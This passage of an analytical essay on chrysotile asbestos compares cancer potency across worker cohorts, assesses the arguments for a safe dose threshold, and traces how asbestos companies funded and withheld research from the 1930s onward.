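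Observing workers could not easily show which column is right at modern limits. At 0.1 f/ml, the textile slope predicts 1.7 extra lung cancers per 1,000 workers, on top of the usual 50. Researchers would have to follow about 67,000 workers until they died to have an even chance of telling that excess from random variation. Because the excess is only 3.5%, a small difference in smoking habits between the workers and the comparison group could also produce or hide it.

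The EPA faced the same choice of cohorts in its 2020 evaluation of chrysotile. The Environmental Protection Network (EPN 2020) explained that the agency estimated the risks of lung cancer and mesothelioma separately and then combined them statistically. The network criticised the agency for setting aside lung cancer studies that had used electron microscopes.

Other critics disagreed about whether the EPA's draft overstated or understated the risk. ADAO (2020), a group that campaigns on asbestos disease, argued that the draft understated it because the EPA relied on textile workers exposed to chrysotile, counted deaths rather than cases, and dropped its usual linear model. Case and colleagues argued that the estimate was too high because the agency left out the Quebec miners. The EPA concluded that several uses of chrysotile posed an unreasonable risk, including to people who worked near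 the material without handling it.

### One to 100 to 500

Expert opinion on chrysotile has moved back and forth. In 1978, F. J. Roe reviewed IARC's second assessment of asbestos and pointed out that the first, in 1973, had rated the cancer risk from chrysotile as small compared with that from crocidolite. The second, in 1977, no longer suggested that chrysotile was less hazardous.

The best-known comparison came later. Hodgson and Darnton (2000), in *The quantitative risks of mesothelioma and lung cancer*, reviewed every cohort for which they could estimate an average cumulative exposure. They measured potency as the percentage of expected deaths that mesothelioma adds for each fibre-year per ml:

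potency (%) = 100 × mesothelioma deaths ÷ (expected deaths from all causes × average exposure)

Hodgson and Darnton adjusted the expected deaths for the age at which people started work. The Quebec miners had 33 mesotheliomas, 5,913 expected deaths and an average exposure of 600 fibre-years per ml, which gives a potency of about 0.0009% of expected deaths per fibre-year per ml. Hodgson and Darnton concluded that the risks of mesothelioma from the same exposure to chrysotile, amosite and crocidolite were broadly in the ratio 1:100:500.

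The ratio applies to fibres visible under a light microscope, which affects the comparison between the two amphiboles. Gilham, Rake and colleagues (2016), in *Pleural mesothelioma and lung cancer risks in relation to occupational history*, counted fibres in patients' lungs with an electron microscope. Only 38% of the crocidolite fibres were wide enough to see with a light microscope, compared with 75% of the amosite. Crocidolite was about 1.3 times as dangerous as amosite per fibre, or 2.6 times per fibre visible under a light microscope. The fivefold difference between the amphiboles may therefore come partly from the counting method. Mesothelioma risk was roughly proportional to the number of amphibole fibres in the lung over a more than hundredfold range, which is hard to reconcile with a high threshold for amphiboles.

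Lung cancer does not follow the 1:100:500 ratio for mesothelioma. Hodgson and Darnton found about 5% excess lung cancer for each fibre-year per ml of either amphibole, but could not reach an equally clear conclusion for chrysotile. Chrysotile causes more lung cancer than mesothelioma, so relying only on the mesothelioma ratio underestimates its harm. *Prevention of Asbestos Exposure in Latin America* cites an average of 6.1 lung cancers for every mesothelioma in chrysotile cohorts.

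Textile cohorts have also made a single mesothelioma figure for chrysotile less convincing. Darnton updated the comparison in 2023, and Case and colleagues added newer results, including those from Asbest in Russia. Their data include the following cohorts:

| Cohort | Mesotheliomas | Expected deaths | Average exposure (fibre-years/ml) | Potency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec miners and millers | 33 | 5,913 | 600 | 0.0009 |
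| Asbest miners and millers | 13 | 11,503 | 33.6 | 0.0033 |
| North Carolina textile workers | 8 | 1,275 | 68.3 | 0.0098 |
| South Carolina textile workers, men | 3 | 571 | 28 | 0.016 |
| South Carolina textile workers, women | 0 | 550 | 26 | 0 |
| Qinghai miners, China | 0 | 174 | 120 | 0 |

If Quebec chrysotile is the 1 in the ratio, chrysotile is about 11 for North Carolina and about 17 for South Carolina men. Amosite would then be roughly ten times as potent as the chrysotile in the North Carolina mills, not a hundred times. Case and colleagues give an average of 0.0014% for all chrysotile and 0.0011% outside textiles. Both averages are close to the Quebec figure because the Quebec cohort is so large and was so heavily exposed.

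The Carolina figures are based on only three mesotheliomas, a count compatible with a true expected number anywhere from about 0.6 to 9. But the textile workers also had much more lung cancer for their exposure, and that finding is based on more cases. According to *Fiber burden and asbestos-related diseases*, each fibre-year per ml raised lung cancer deaths by 0.77% in textile cohorts, 0.34% in cement production and 0.025% in mining. Not all of these cohorts breathed chrysotile alone.

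Fibre length may explain part of the thirtyfold gap between textiles and mining. Textile mills bought the longest fibres, and *Increased lung cancer mortality among chrysotile asbestos textile workers* reports that lung cancer was more strongly associated with long thin fibres. Exposure measurements count long and short fibres equally, so 1 f/ml in a mill could be more dangerous than 1 f/ml in a mine. Case and colleagues suggest amphiboles as another explanation for the South Carolina results, since several studies found them in workers' lungs there. Errors in the old dust records could also have widened the gap. If earlier researchers overestimated how much the Quebec miners inhaled, they underestimated the danger of each fibre.

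### Quebec and the tremolite argument

Researchers at McGill University registered the Quebec cohort in 1966 to study the effects of pure chrysotile. In *Mesothelioma in Quebec Chrysotile Miners and Millers* (1997), McDonald, Case and colleagues followed 9,780 men born between 1891 and 1920, of whom 8,009 had died by the end of 1992. They attributed 38 deaths to mesothelioma, 33 among miners and millers and 5 among workers at a small factory that had also used amphiboles. In a related analysis, lung cancer deaths among the miners and millers were 37% higher than expected.

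Among the miners and millers of Thetford Mines, 25 of 4,125 deaths were from mesothelioma, compared with 8 of 3,331 among those at the town of Asbestos, although the chrysotile in the two places seemed similar. At Thetford, the risk rose with years worked in five central mines but not with years worked in ten outlying ones. The rock in the central mines contained more tremolite, an amphibole that occurs naturally alongside chrysotile.

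Autopsies supported this. The lungs of 14 Thetford men with mesothelioma typically contained 104 tremolite fibres per microgram of dried tissue and only 13 chrysotile fibres, even though tremolite was a very small part of the dust. McDonald and his colleagues concluded that the difference between the mines was mineralogical and probably due to how long amphiboles stay in the lung.

They also found no link between mesothelioma and how much dust a man had breathed. If chrysotile were the cause, the men with the heaviest exposure should have had more of the disease. But their dust estimates were poor, and poor estimates tend to hide a real relationship. Length of service is easier to measure, and in the main Thetford complex 20 years of work multiplied the odds of mesothelioma by 2.3.

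Tremolite is a good explanation for the differences within Quebec, but that doesn't make commercial chrysotile safe. Case and colleagues cite recent mineral analyses that found tremolite or a similar amphibole in every Canadian chrysotile source tested, and they accept that chrysotile itself may cause mesothelioma at very high doses. A carpenter who saws an asbestos-cement sheet inhales any tremolite in it along with the chrysotile. Lemen (2004), a former NIOSH official who has testified for people suing asbestos companies, quotes a review for WHO that linked "commercial grades of chrysotile" to lung cancer and mesothelioma, a phrase that covers chrysotile as companies sold it, including impurities.

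*Cancer mortality among workers exposed to amphibole-free chrysotile asbestos* compared 515 men at a Chinese asbestos plant, where the chrysotile contained little or no amphibole, with 650 workers who had no dust exposure. After adjustment for age and smoking, the asbestos workers had 6.6 times the risk of lung cancer. The air contained 7.6 f/ml in the raw material section and 4.5 f/ml in the textile section, close to the 5 f/ml that American law allowed from 1972 to 1976. The plant may have been dustier before these measurements, so the result does not prove that 5 f/ml alone caused the higher risk. It does make tremolite, an amphibole, an unlikely explanation for chrysotile's link with lung cancer.

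### How long the fibres stay

The argument from biopersistence, the time a fibre survives in the lung, applies to pure chrysotile as well. Case and colleagues list average clearance rates from published studies, which convert to half-lives, the time it takes the lung to remove half the fibres:

| Mineral | Average clearance per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Chrysotile | 6.36 | About 40 days |
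| Amosite | 0.19 | 3.6 years |
| Tremolite | 0.14 | 5 years |
| Crocidolite | 0.092 | 7.5 years |

If a person breathes in the same number of fibres every day, the number in the lung eventually levels off, when clearance equals intake. With these averages, the lung would then hold about 70 times as much crocidolite as chrysotile (6.36 ÷ 0.092). That could account for much of the difference in mesothelioma risk.

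Published estimates of how fast the lungs clear chrysotile vary widely around the average, from 0.086 to 25.3 per year, or half-lives from about 8 years to 10 days. At the slowest rate, chrysotile lasts as long as crocidolite. Case and colleagues acknowledge that chrysotile built up in the lungs of Quebec miners, who breathed very high concentrations for decades.

Chrysotile's fast clearance from the lung helps most after exposure stops. Someone who works in dust every day inhales new fibres as the lung removes old ones, and fibres can do damage before they are cleared. Chrysotile textile workers had a lot of lung cancer despite the fibre's short half-life, so persistence can't be the only thing that makes fibres dangerous.

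### The miners and millers of Asbest

The largest study of chrysotile workers covers the mine and mills at Asbest, in the Urals. *Cancer mortality in chrysotile miners and millers, Russian Federation* (Schüz, Kovalevskiy and colleagues, 2024) followed 30,445 people, 32% of them women, who had worked there for at least a year between 1975 and 2010. By the end of 2015, 11,110 had died. Lung cancer deaths among men rose with exposure to dust. Only 13 people died of mesothelioma, but the risk was 7.6 times as high among people with at least 80 fibre-years per ml as among those with little exposure. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 49.5.

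In a follow-up, *Cause-specific mortality among workers in asbestos mining and enrichment factories*, Olsson, Schüz and colleagues (2025) compared the workers with other people in the region. They found 20% more lung cancer deaths than expected among the men, and the excess rose from 2% at low dust exposure to 30% at the highest. Women had a 35% excess, but it was based on only 41 deaths and could be due to chance.

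These increases are small compared with the Chinese results, but the true effect may be larger. The men's overall death rate was 14% below the regional rate because the company hired healthy people and examined them regularly. The regional rate is therefore probably too high a baseline. Many of the men also died before an asbestos cancer was likely to appear. *Occupational cohort study of current and former workers exposed to chrysotile*, an earlier profile of the cohort, gives their average age at death as 59.4.

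The researchers may have missed mesotheliomas too. In Quebec, only 18 of the 38 victims had death certificates with the code for cancer of the pleura, and researchers used pathologists' records and other studies to find cases. In Asbest, a physician read the wording of the death certificates, which is better than using codes but cannot reveal a mesothelioma that the certifying doctor did not recognise.

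Olsson and colleagues found some evidence that dust control in the mills had helped. Among men hired before 1975 who stayed at least 15 years, mill workers had 39% more lung cancer deaths than miners. Men hired later showed no clear difference, but only 14 of the mill workers among them had died of lung cancer, too few to show how much the risk had fallen.

Critics have reason to be cautious about the study because the Russian Ministry of Health paid for it, and Russia opposes international controls on the chrysotile trade. According to IARC's questions and answers on the study (2024), the Izmerov institute in Moscow supplied the raw dust measurements and death certificate information. Several of the institute's scientists co-wrote the study.

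IARC's own staff estimated the exposures and coded the causes of death, and they linked the two datasets only when they were ready to calculate risks. An international board checked progress every year. The researchers also compared samples of the records with independent sources, such as salary payments. These precautions would catch many errors but might not reveal that someone had selected which records to supply.

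The results give some reassurance about bias, since they contradict the Russian government's position that there is no evidence that chrysotile is harmful. Biased data could still have understated the risk without hiding it. The study is therefore more reliable as evidence that chrysotile causes cancer than as evidence of how few cancers it causes.

### The case for a threshold

The main argument for a safe dose is biological. Goodman, Rhomberg and colleagues argue in *Challenges in defining thresholds for health effects* (2025) that asbestos does not react directly with DNA. Instead, they say, it kills cells and causes inflammation, and cancer develops because the tissue has to keep regenerating. If so, a few fibres that the body clears or tolerates would not start the process. They compare asbestos with chloroform, which causes cancer in rodents only at doses high enough to kill cells,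 although they note that asbestos, unlike chloroform, accumulates.

This is plausible, but they also acknowledge that scientists have not fully established how asbestos causes mesothelioma. Smokers and people whose lungs are already inflamed may also fall ill from fewer additional fibres, so the safe dose for a whole workforce could be far below that for a typical worker. This is one reason many regulators prefer the no-threshold model for cancer.

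Even if a threshold exists, it is hard to find. Case and colleagues looked for the lowest exposure of any Quebec miner with mesothelioma. They report values from 18 to 50 fibre-years per ml, depending on how they converted the old dust counts, and 68 for the lowest case with a certain diagnosis. Goodman and colleagues give 135.7 for the same cohort, from a preliminary analysis that excluded more cases. The estimates vary more than sevenfold with decisions about measurements and diagnoses.

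The lowest exposure at which a case appeared is also not a threshold, because a rare disease will be absent from most small or lightly exposed groups anyway. About 4,000 Quebec men worked for less than two years, and none of them had mesothelioma. Suppose they averaged 20 fibre-years per ml and 80% of them had died. With Quebec's own potency, the no-threshold model predicts:

3,200 deaths × 0.000009 × 20 ≈ 0.6 mesotheliomas

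A count of zero is then more likely than not. The same is true of the Qinghai miners, whom Case and colleagues cite as a group with fairly high exposure and no mesothelioma. At the average potency for chrysotile, the expected number of cases in that cohort was about 0.6. However, Wang, Yano and colleagues (2013), in *Cancer Mortality in Chinese Chrysotile Asbestos Miners*, followed 1,539 men there for 26 years and found a lung cancer death rate 4.7 times the expected rate.

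Case and colleagues also fitted a curve to the Quebec data:

mesothelioma rate = A × log₁₀(exposure) + B

When A is positive, this curve always reaches zero at some exposure above zero, because the logarithm keeps falling as exposure approaches zero. They treat that point as the threshold. The method would therefore give a threshold even if the true relationship had none, and they acknowledge that it cannot prove one exists. They tried 10,000 random ways of grouping the workers and averaged the results from the roughly 8% that gave a statistically significant relationship. The averages were 35.9 and 65.9 fibre-years per ml, depending on the dust conversion.

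A simulation described by Goodman and colleagues is fairer, because it compares straight-line models with and without a threshold across several chrysotile cohorts. A threshold fitted better in 72% of the runs, at an average of 25.6 fibre-years per ml, with most estimates between 3.3 and 52.9. Other models in the same article give thresholds of up to 90 and 162. These results give some support to the idea of a threshold, but they do not establish what dose it would be. They are also not fully independent of the Quebec analysis, because Bruce Case co-wrote both articles and Andrey Korchevskiy, who co-wrote the Quebec article, did calculations for the Goodman article.

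*Cellular defense mechanisms against asbestos fibers*, a 2025 review, relies on evidence from people with very low exposure. It cites research finding that mesothelioma rates among American women did not rise as asbestos use increased and did not differ between cities and the countryside. This is good evidence that asbestos in ordinary outdoor air has little effect, but it is consistent with either a safe threshold or a very small risk.

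The proposed thresholds offer little support for the limits that governments and hygienists used. Case and colleagues estimate a threshold of 6.38 mppcf-years in the original dust unit, which a worker at the American limit of 5 mppcf would have passed in about 15 months. At 2 f/ml, a worker reaches their lower fibre estimate, 35.9 fibre-years per ml, in 18 years and the higher one in 33. Even the 1 f/ml that experts at Oxford recommended for chrysotile in 1989 adds up to 40 fibre-years over a 40-year career, and Olsson and colleagues report a raised risk of mesothelioma at Asbest from that level.

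A limit of 0.1 f/ml is easier to defend. Forty-five years at that concentration gives 4.5 fibre-years per ml, below nearly all the proposed thresholds. But those thresholds are for mesothelioma, and most of the cancers that chrysotile causes are lung cancers. For a working life at 0.1 f/ml, the textile slopes predict about two deaths per 1,000 workers and the mining slopes about one per 10,000. If there were a threshold above that exposure, there would be no deaths. No existing cohort is large enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

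## Industry-funded studies, withheld findings and how far they explain the consensus

Asbestos companies paid for much of the early American research on asbestos and disease, and some of their contracts let them withhold the results. Lawsuits from the 1970s onwards made public many of the companies' letters, contracts and laboratory notes, which leave little doubt that companies withheld evidence of cancer. But doctors and officials already believed in controlled use by 1931, before the companies had any such evidence to hide, so concealment can help explain only why the belief lasted.

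### The Metropolitan Life survey and the letters of 1935

In 1929 officials from the American asbestos industry asked the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company whether dust was a hazard in their factories and what they should do about it. Anthony Lanza, a physician at the insurer, wrote up the resulting survey with two colleagues, McConnell and Fehnel. It took more than five years to appear in the US Public Health Service's journal, as *Effects of the Inhalation of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* (1935). In it, they wrote that the industry had seemed "quite uninformed" about any lung disease caused by the dust when it approached the insurer.

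If so, its leaders had missed the published medical literature. A British pathologist, William Cooke, named asbestosis in the *British Medical Journal* in 1927. Tweedale and Hansen (1998), in *Protecting the Workers*, count at least a dozen medical publications that discussed it in the next two years. According to an article in the magazine *Science for the People*, American and Canadian insurers had stopped selling personal life insurance to asbestos workers by 1918.

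Lanza also removed a sentence from his text before publication at the request of Johns-Manville's lawyers, according to *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making*, a podcast from a law firm that sues asbestos companies. The sentence was "It is possible for uncomplicated asbestosis to result fatally". The word "uncomplicated" mattered because many early victims also had tuberculosis, which employers could blame instead.

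The deletion kept the fact that asbestosis can be fatal out of a report that American doctors and officials were likely to rely on. Readers of British journals could still learn it, since Cooke's patient had died of asbestosis and an inquest had confirmed the cause.

The best-known letters date from the same year. The editor of the trade magazine *Asbestos* had asked Sumner Simpson, president of another manufacturer, Raybestos-Manhattan, for permission to print an article on asbestosis. On 1 October 1935 Simpson wrote to Vandiver Brown, Johns-Manville's attorney, "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". He added that the magazine had been very decent about not reprinting the British articles on the disease. *Five Decades of Deceit*, a law firm's page, gives the text but wrongly calls Simpson the head of Johns-Manville.

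Lawyers found the letters in Raybestos-Manhattan's files during a lawsuit more than 40 years later. A 1978 *Washington Post* story, carried by Common Dreams (2024), reports that a judge who read them concluded that they reflected "a conscious effort by the industry" to play down the danger because it feared lawsuits. Company papers also became public through congressional hearings in 1978.

The letters show what the two men wanted more clearly than what they achieved. They could influence a trade magazine that depended on their industry, but they had no power over the British journals. They kept information mostly from American managers and suppliers, who could have installed fans or warned workers.

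### The Saranac contract and Gardner's mice

In November 1936 nine companies, including Johns-Manville and Raybestos-Manhattan, agreed to pay the Saranac Laboratory in New York State about $5,000 a year for experiments on asbestos dust. According to the same podcast, the companies owned the results and would publish them only "if deemed desirable". Keasbey & Mattison, one of the nine, also told Brown in a letter, *Saranac Laboratory Report on Asbestos Dust Experiments* (1948), that the laboratory's report was confidential and belonged to those who had advanced the funds.

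Le Roy Gardner, the laboratory's director, was the leading American authority on dust disease in animals. In 1943 he reported to Johns-Manville that 81.8% of a group of mice had developed tumours after breathing chrysotile. The fullest account comes from Schepers (1995), in *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries*, who later ran the laboratory and printed Gardner's handwritten notes. The percentage refers to 9 mice out of 11. The notes describe the animals as follows:

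| Finding in Gardner's notes | Mice |
|---|---|
| Lung cancer that had spread to the liver and spleen | 1 |
| Lung tumour, with many more tumours in the abdomen | 1 |
| Possibly malignant, but marked as debatable or with a question mark | 2 |
| Adenomas (benign growths) or similar | 5 |
| No tumour | 2 |

So two of the mice probably or certainly had cancer, and at most four or five did. Schepers writes that most of the tumours were malignant, and the podcast counts all nine as malignant, but the notes support neither claim.

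A high rate of tumours of any kind would still matter if unexposed mice had a much lower rate. Gardner kept no unexposed mice alongside the exposed ones, so he compared his figure with the usual rate in that strain. Schepers gives the difference as sixfold. The podcast gives it as sixteenfold, but its own figure of about 19% for the comparison animals makes it roughly fourfold.

The notes number the mice up to 19, with eight numbers missing. Even if those eight animals existed and had no tumours, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the ordinary rate was 19%, nine or more of the 19 mice would have tumours in about one in 200 such experiments. The comparison with that rate is more open to doubt, because mice get more tumours as they age, and Gardner's animals had breathed dust for one to two years.

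Gardner knew his evidence was incomplete. Gardner himself is said to have advised the companies to leave cancer out of the report. He applied to the National Cancer Institute for money to repeat the experiment with a cancer-resistant strain and proper controls. Philip Enterline, the epidemiologist who began the argument over the early cancer evidence, took this as a sign that Gardner did not believe his own result. Schepers answers that researchers often repeat work they believe in. Gardner had probably found a strong lead, but not yet proof.

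Schepers, who saw the slides in 1949, recalls that the mice had cancers but no asbestosis. This made the lead especially valuable, because it was evidence against the theory that the cancer developed only from scarring.

Gardner died in 1946 with his monograph unpublished. The laboratory sent it to Kenneth Lynch, a pathologist who had described one of the first American cases of lung cancer in an asbestos worker, and Lynch recommended publishing it unmodified. The companies received a version in the autumn of 1948. Brown invited Keasbey & Mattison to discuss the report in the Johns-Manville boardroom that November. In its letter to Brown, the firm called the tumour experiments "inconclusive" and asked him to delete the paragraph headed "Neoplasm". Gardner's successor, Arthur Vorwald, published a shortened version in 1951 that did not mention the tumours.

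Although a result from 11 mice without controls could fairly be called "inconclusive", that was a poor reason to delete it. A journal could have printed it with a warning, and other laboratories could then have tried to repeat it.

### The second experiment and the Quebec file

The laboratory did repeat the experiment. Between 1951 and 1953, Vorwald exposed 179 cancer-resistant mice to chrysotile at about 5 million particles per cubic foot, the American limit at the time, and kept 181 others in clean air. After 14 months, 9.5% of the exposed mice (about 17) and 5.5% of the controls (about 10) had lung tumours, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the laboratory's statistician reported that by the time all the mice had died, the exposed group's risk was 5.7 times that of the controls.

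This experiment had the controls that Gardner's lacked, and it tested dust at a level employers were telling workers was safe. Nobody published it. Schepers gave the statistics to the sponsor, the Quebec Asbestos Mining Association, and urged Vorwald, who had taken the slides to another university, to write up the study. Without the slides, nobody can tell how many of the tumours were malignant.

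Companies could also shape results through experimental design. The manufacturer Owens-Illinois paid Saranac to test Kaylo, an insulation material that was 15% asbestos, and Schepers published the findings in 1955. The researchers killed a few animals every three months to see how soon the lungs reacted, so very few lived long enough to develop cancer. Schepers explains that the sponsor wanted to know whether the dust was harmful, and that nobody designed the study to look for cancer.

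The laboratory also held human evidence. In 1949, as a visiting researcher for the South African government, Schepers found a file there on Quebec asbestos workers containing nine lung cancers and two mesotheliomas. The mining association's lawyer, Ivan Sabourin, had delivered the cases to Gardner by hand a few years earlier. When Schepers mentioned them in Quebec, the companies' doctors were astonished. They knew of only six lung cancers among about 6,000 current employees, because Sabourin was collecting retired men's cases. Schepers said that Vorwald then reprimanded him, the slides of the mice disappeared from the files, and Brown flew to South Africa to try to retrieve Schepers's report.

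Schepers was writing more than 40 years after these events, and he had a stake in the matter. Schachtman Law (2020), the blog of a lawyer who defends companies, describes him as a paid expert in asbestos cases and calls some of his testimony wild. Nobody else confirms the trip to South Africa or the final figure of 5.7. But Gardner's notes and the Keasbey & Mattison letter, which don't depend on his memory, are enough to show that the companies knew of the first tumours and wanted them left out.

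Retellings have also exaggerated the story. In *Hazards of unsettling the dust*, a 2001 review in Times Higher Education, the epidemiologist Morris Greenberg writes that Vorwald lost his job for repeating Gardner's experiment. Schepers, however, remembers that Vorwald's five-year contract ran out and that Lanza, by then a vice-president of the laboratory's parent foundation, had it extended so that Vorwald could finish.

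### Braun and Truan's study of Quebec miners

By 1956 doctors at the Quebec mines had recorded cases of lung cancer. Kenneth Smith, the medical director of Johns-Manville, and Paul Cartier, who ran the clinic at Thetford Mines, suggested a study, and the mining association commissioned it from the Industrial Hygiene Foundation in Pittsburgh. Braun and Walmer delivered the full report, *An Epidemiological Study of Lung Cancer in Asbestos Miners* (1957), to the association. The version that Daniel Braun and David Truan published in a medical journal the following year found no significant excess of lung cancer among the miners.

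Critics have accused the researchers of deleting results before publication. The full report, which later became a plaintiff's exhibit in a lawsuit, has a section on asbestosis and lung cancer. The link between the two was one of the questions the association had asked the foundation to answer.

Even with nothing deleted, the study was a weak test. It covered 5,958 people whom the companies employed in 1950 and who had at least five years' exposure, and it followed them only until the end of 1955. Their average age was 41. About 70% had worked in the industry for less than the 20 years that Doll's study required. Of the 187 who died, nine had confirmed lung cancer and three more had suspected lung cancer.

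Suppose that six lung cancer deaths would have occurred even without asbestos exposure. By the usual statistical standard, which the report adopts, the researchers would have needed 11 deaths to call the excess significant. Later research on the Quebec miners found 37% more lung cancer deaths than expected. If the true excess were that size, a study like this one would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

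The choice of subjects also mattered, because the researchers traced workers who left after 1950 but left out anyone who had retired earlier. Sabourin had been collecting cancer cases among these earlier retirees since the 1940s. The report thanks him and Smith for their help, and both had known about the Saranac cases for years. Schepers thought the researchers themselves probably had not known about them.

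Much of Braun and Walmer's criticism of earlier work is sound. They pointed out that pathologists tend to receive unusual cases, so a high proportion of cancers among autopsies is weak evidence of the risk to living workers. One British series had found lung cancer in 14.1% of people with asbestosis, but a London chest hospital found it in 21.3% of all autopsies. They had less to say against Doll's study, though they objected that it covered only 113 men, none of them miners.

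Braun and Walmer's treatment of the animal evidence looks much worse in hindsight. They dismissed Nordmann and Sorge's experiment on mice partly because no one else had duplicated it. If Schepers is right, the association that paid for their report had received the results of such an experiment in 1952 and 1954. A doctor who read the published literature in 1958 would have thought the German finding was almost the only one of its kind.

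### Georgia-Pacific's studies

Companies kept paying for studies long after most of the early documents had come out. In the 1970s, Georgia-Pacific sold a joint compound, a paste for filling the seams between wall panels, that contained chrysotile. In 2005 it began funding research to help defend itself against lawsuits. The Center for Public Integrity (2013), a news organisation, counts 13 resulting articles in scientific journals. Some of the researchers recreated the old product, exposed rats to it, and reported that the fibres soon left the animals' lungs and posed no cancer threat.

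*Matter of New York City Asbestos Litig* (Andrias, 2013), a New York appeals court opinion in a dispute over Georgia-Pacific's records, describes how the company managed the work. Stewart Holm, its director of toxicology, took on a special role under the in-house lawyers and co-wrote all but two of the articles. Holm and a company lawyer discussed the manuscripts of those two at length with the researchers and suggested changes. Both articles stated that the company had taken no part in designing the study, analysing the data or preparing the manuscript.

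David Bernstein, the toxicologist whose review the International Chrysotile Association sent to Pakistan, was the lead author of several of the articles. The articles described his funding as a grant, but there had been no grant proposal, and Georgia-Pacific paid him by the hour. He was also one of its expert witnesses. The company later issued corrections, but they still did not mention the lawyer's part.

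The court's decision was narrower than some accounts suggest. It ordered Georgia-Pacific to hand over the raw data and to let a judge read its internal messages in private, because the messages "could have been in furtherance of a fraud". That is a low standard, and the court did not find that any result was false. The company denied fraud. Even so, a defence lawyer's blog discussed the ruling under the title *A Cautionary Tale on How Not to Sponsor a Scientific Study* (2013).

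Studies commonly find that chrysotile clears rapidly, so the lawyers' involvement does not make this finding wrong, but it deprives readers of information they need to judge how far to trust it. The articles appeared from 2008 onwards, after the European Union's ban, and the company planned to use them in court. They are evidence of how an industry can influence the literature, but they cannot explain what doctors believed in 1950.

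### The historians' dispute

Some writers see concealment as the main reason the danger lasted so long. Lilienfeld (1991), in *The silence*, argues that the industry and many of its insurers systematically developed and then suppressed information on cancer, and that hundreds of thousands of people died as a result. *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law* goes further, denying that there was ever a legitimate scientific dispute about asbestos and cancer. Barry Castleman, who assembled much of the American evidence, and the historians Geoffrey Tweedale and Jock McCulloch also argue that concealment sustained the belief in safe use.

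Peter Bartrip, who reconstructed the negotiations over the 1931 regulations, takes the opposite view. In *The Way from Dusty Death* (2001), his history of the British manufacturer Turner & Newall, he argues that the company and its regulators behaved reasonably given what people knew at the time. Melling (2005) reviewed the book and noted that Bartrip had at times turned to polemic, as in an article about the medical degrees of Irving Selikoff, who had shown the scale of cancer among American insulation workers.

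Tweedale's work with Philip Hansen is less one-sided than the quarrel suggests. They argue that if there was a cover-up in Britain, the companies could not have managed it alone. Government inspectors visited the factories, and from 1931 government medical boards examined many of the workers every year.

The boards did not examine everyone at risk, partly because the industry had lobbied for limits on the scheme. At Turner & Newall's main factory in Rochdale, the scheme covered about 500 people, half the workforce. It excluded insulation workers and people who made brake linings. Workers had to claim compensation within three years of leaving, although asbestosis often took longer to appear. In 1932 Merewether found that packers and warehousemen were also in danger and recommended including them. The manufacturers met beforehand to arrange "an organised line of resistance".

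The companies behaved badly here, but they weren't concealing science, because the government's own doctor had made the finding and the officials they were arguing with had read it. The episode supports Bartrip's claim that the state knew the main facts about asbestosis, but counts against his view that the companies acted reasonably on those facts.

Turner & Newall had private information about cancer. According to Greenberg's review, the firm passed Gardner's uncensored report to its head of research, who told managers that a link with lung cancer was quite plausible because he knew of several cases among the company's employees. The firm later tried to stop Doll from publishing. Bartrip's case is therefore strongest for the early 1930s, when even the unions' medical adviser expected dust control to work, and much weaker after about 1943.

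Many of the people who supply the evidence have worked for one side in court. Castleman and Schepers have both testified for people suing asbestos companies. Selikoff testified for members of the insulators' union, and the historian David Rosner has also testified in asbestos cases. On the other side, Vorwald was a defence expert for almost three decades, according to Schepers, and Bernstein testified for Georgia-Pacific and another manufacturer. Greenberg (2008) writes that the industry gave large rewards to respected scientists who became more optimistic than the evidence allowed.

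The Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, funded Tweedale's research, so he is less open to this objection. But his documents also came from litigation. Chase Manhattan Bank sued Turner & Newall over the cost of removing asbestos from its New York skyscraper, and the bank's lawyers microfilmed a million of the company's records. Chase lost in 1995, and the films became available to historians.

Litigation affects which documents become famous. Lawyers for sick workers look for the most damaging letters, and few people publicize a memo that approves a new ventilation system. A reader who knows only the published extracts will probably think the companies were more single-minded than they were. Missing documents bias the record in the other direction, as with the Saranac slides.

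### What doctors could already read

The argument for honest error depends on how much of the damaging evidence was public, and much of it was. *Pulmonary Asbestosis III* (Lynch and Smith, 1935) described a lung cancer in a man with asbestosis, but hardly anyone took notice, according to a later lecture, *Pott and the prospects for prevention*. A 1938 supplement to the ILO's encyclopedia of occupational health mentioned cancer in connection with asbestos, according to *Global Asbestos Disaster*. In the late 1940s Merewether reported lung cancer in 13.2% of autopsies on people with asbestosis, compared with 1.3% for silicosis, the lung disease caused by quartz dust.

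American doctors could learn of the link between asbestosis and lung cancer without reading British government reports. *Asbestosis and Cancer of the Lung* (1949), an editorial in the Journal of the American Medical Association, reported that many investigators had until recently thought the combination a coincidence. Braun and Walmer later complained that the editorial treated the link as settled. Also in 1949, Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer specialist, listed asbestos as a carcinogen in a US government monograph.

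| Period | In open print | Known to companies but unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| 1930–1935 | British survey of asbestosis; first reports of lung cancer | Lanza's sentence on deaths from asbestosis |
| 1938–1943 | German papers on lung cancer, and tumours in mice | Gardner's mice |
| 1944–1949 | Merewether's autopsy figures; the American editorial; Hueper's monograph | Eleven cancers in Quebec workers, two of them mesotheliomas |
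| 1951–1955 | Gardner's experiments without the tumours; Doll's study | Mice exposed at about 5 mppcf, with controls |

An attentive doctor could have known by 1949 that people with asbestosis got lung cancer unusually often. Many experts doubted the link because the numbers were small, because smoking was spreading, or because they expected better dust control to solve the problem. Concealment therefore does not explain why so many of them were slow to accept it.

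Unpublished findings from Gardner's mouse experiments suggested that cancer could develop without asbestosis, and those from later mouse experiments suggested that it could develop at the legal exposure limit. The Quebec file, also unpublished, suggested that chrysotile miners got mesothelioma, more than ten years before doctors in South Africa linked the disease to crocidolite. Defenders of controlled use relied on the opposite view on all three points, and the literature published before 1955 gave them little reason to change it.

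The companies therefore withheld less than the strongest accusations imply, but what they withheld was unusually relevant. Despite claims to the contrary, there was a legitimate scientific dispute about whether cancer could occur without scarring and at what dose. The companies took part in it while holding results that the other participants could not see.

### What earlier disclosure would have changed

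Regulators' reactions to published findings suggest how they would have reacted to the withheld ones. After Doll's 1955 study, the American limit stayed at 5 mppcf for another 15 years, and world asbestos production kept rising for 20 years. Tweedale and Hansen note that Britain did not make lung cancer in asbestos workers a compensable industrial disease until 1985. If a sound study of dead workers had so little effect, publishing the 1943 results from 11 mice would probably not have led to a ban or even a lower limit.

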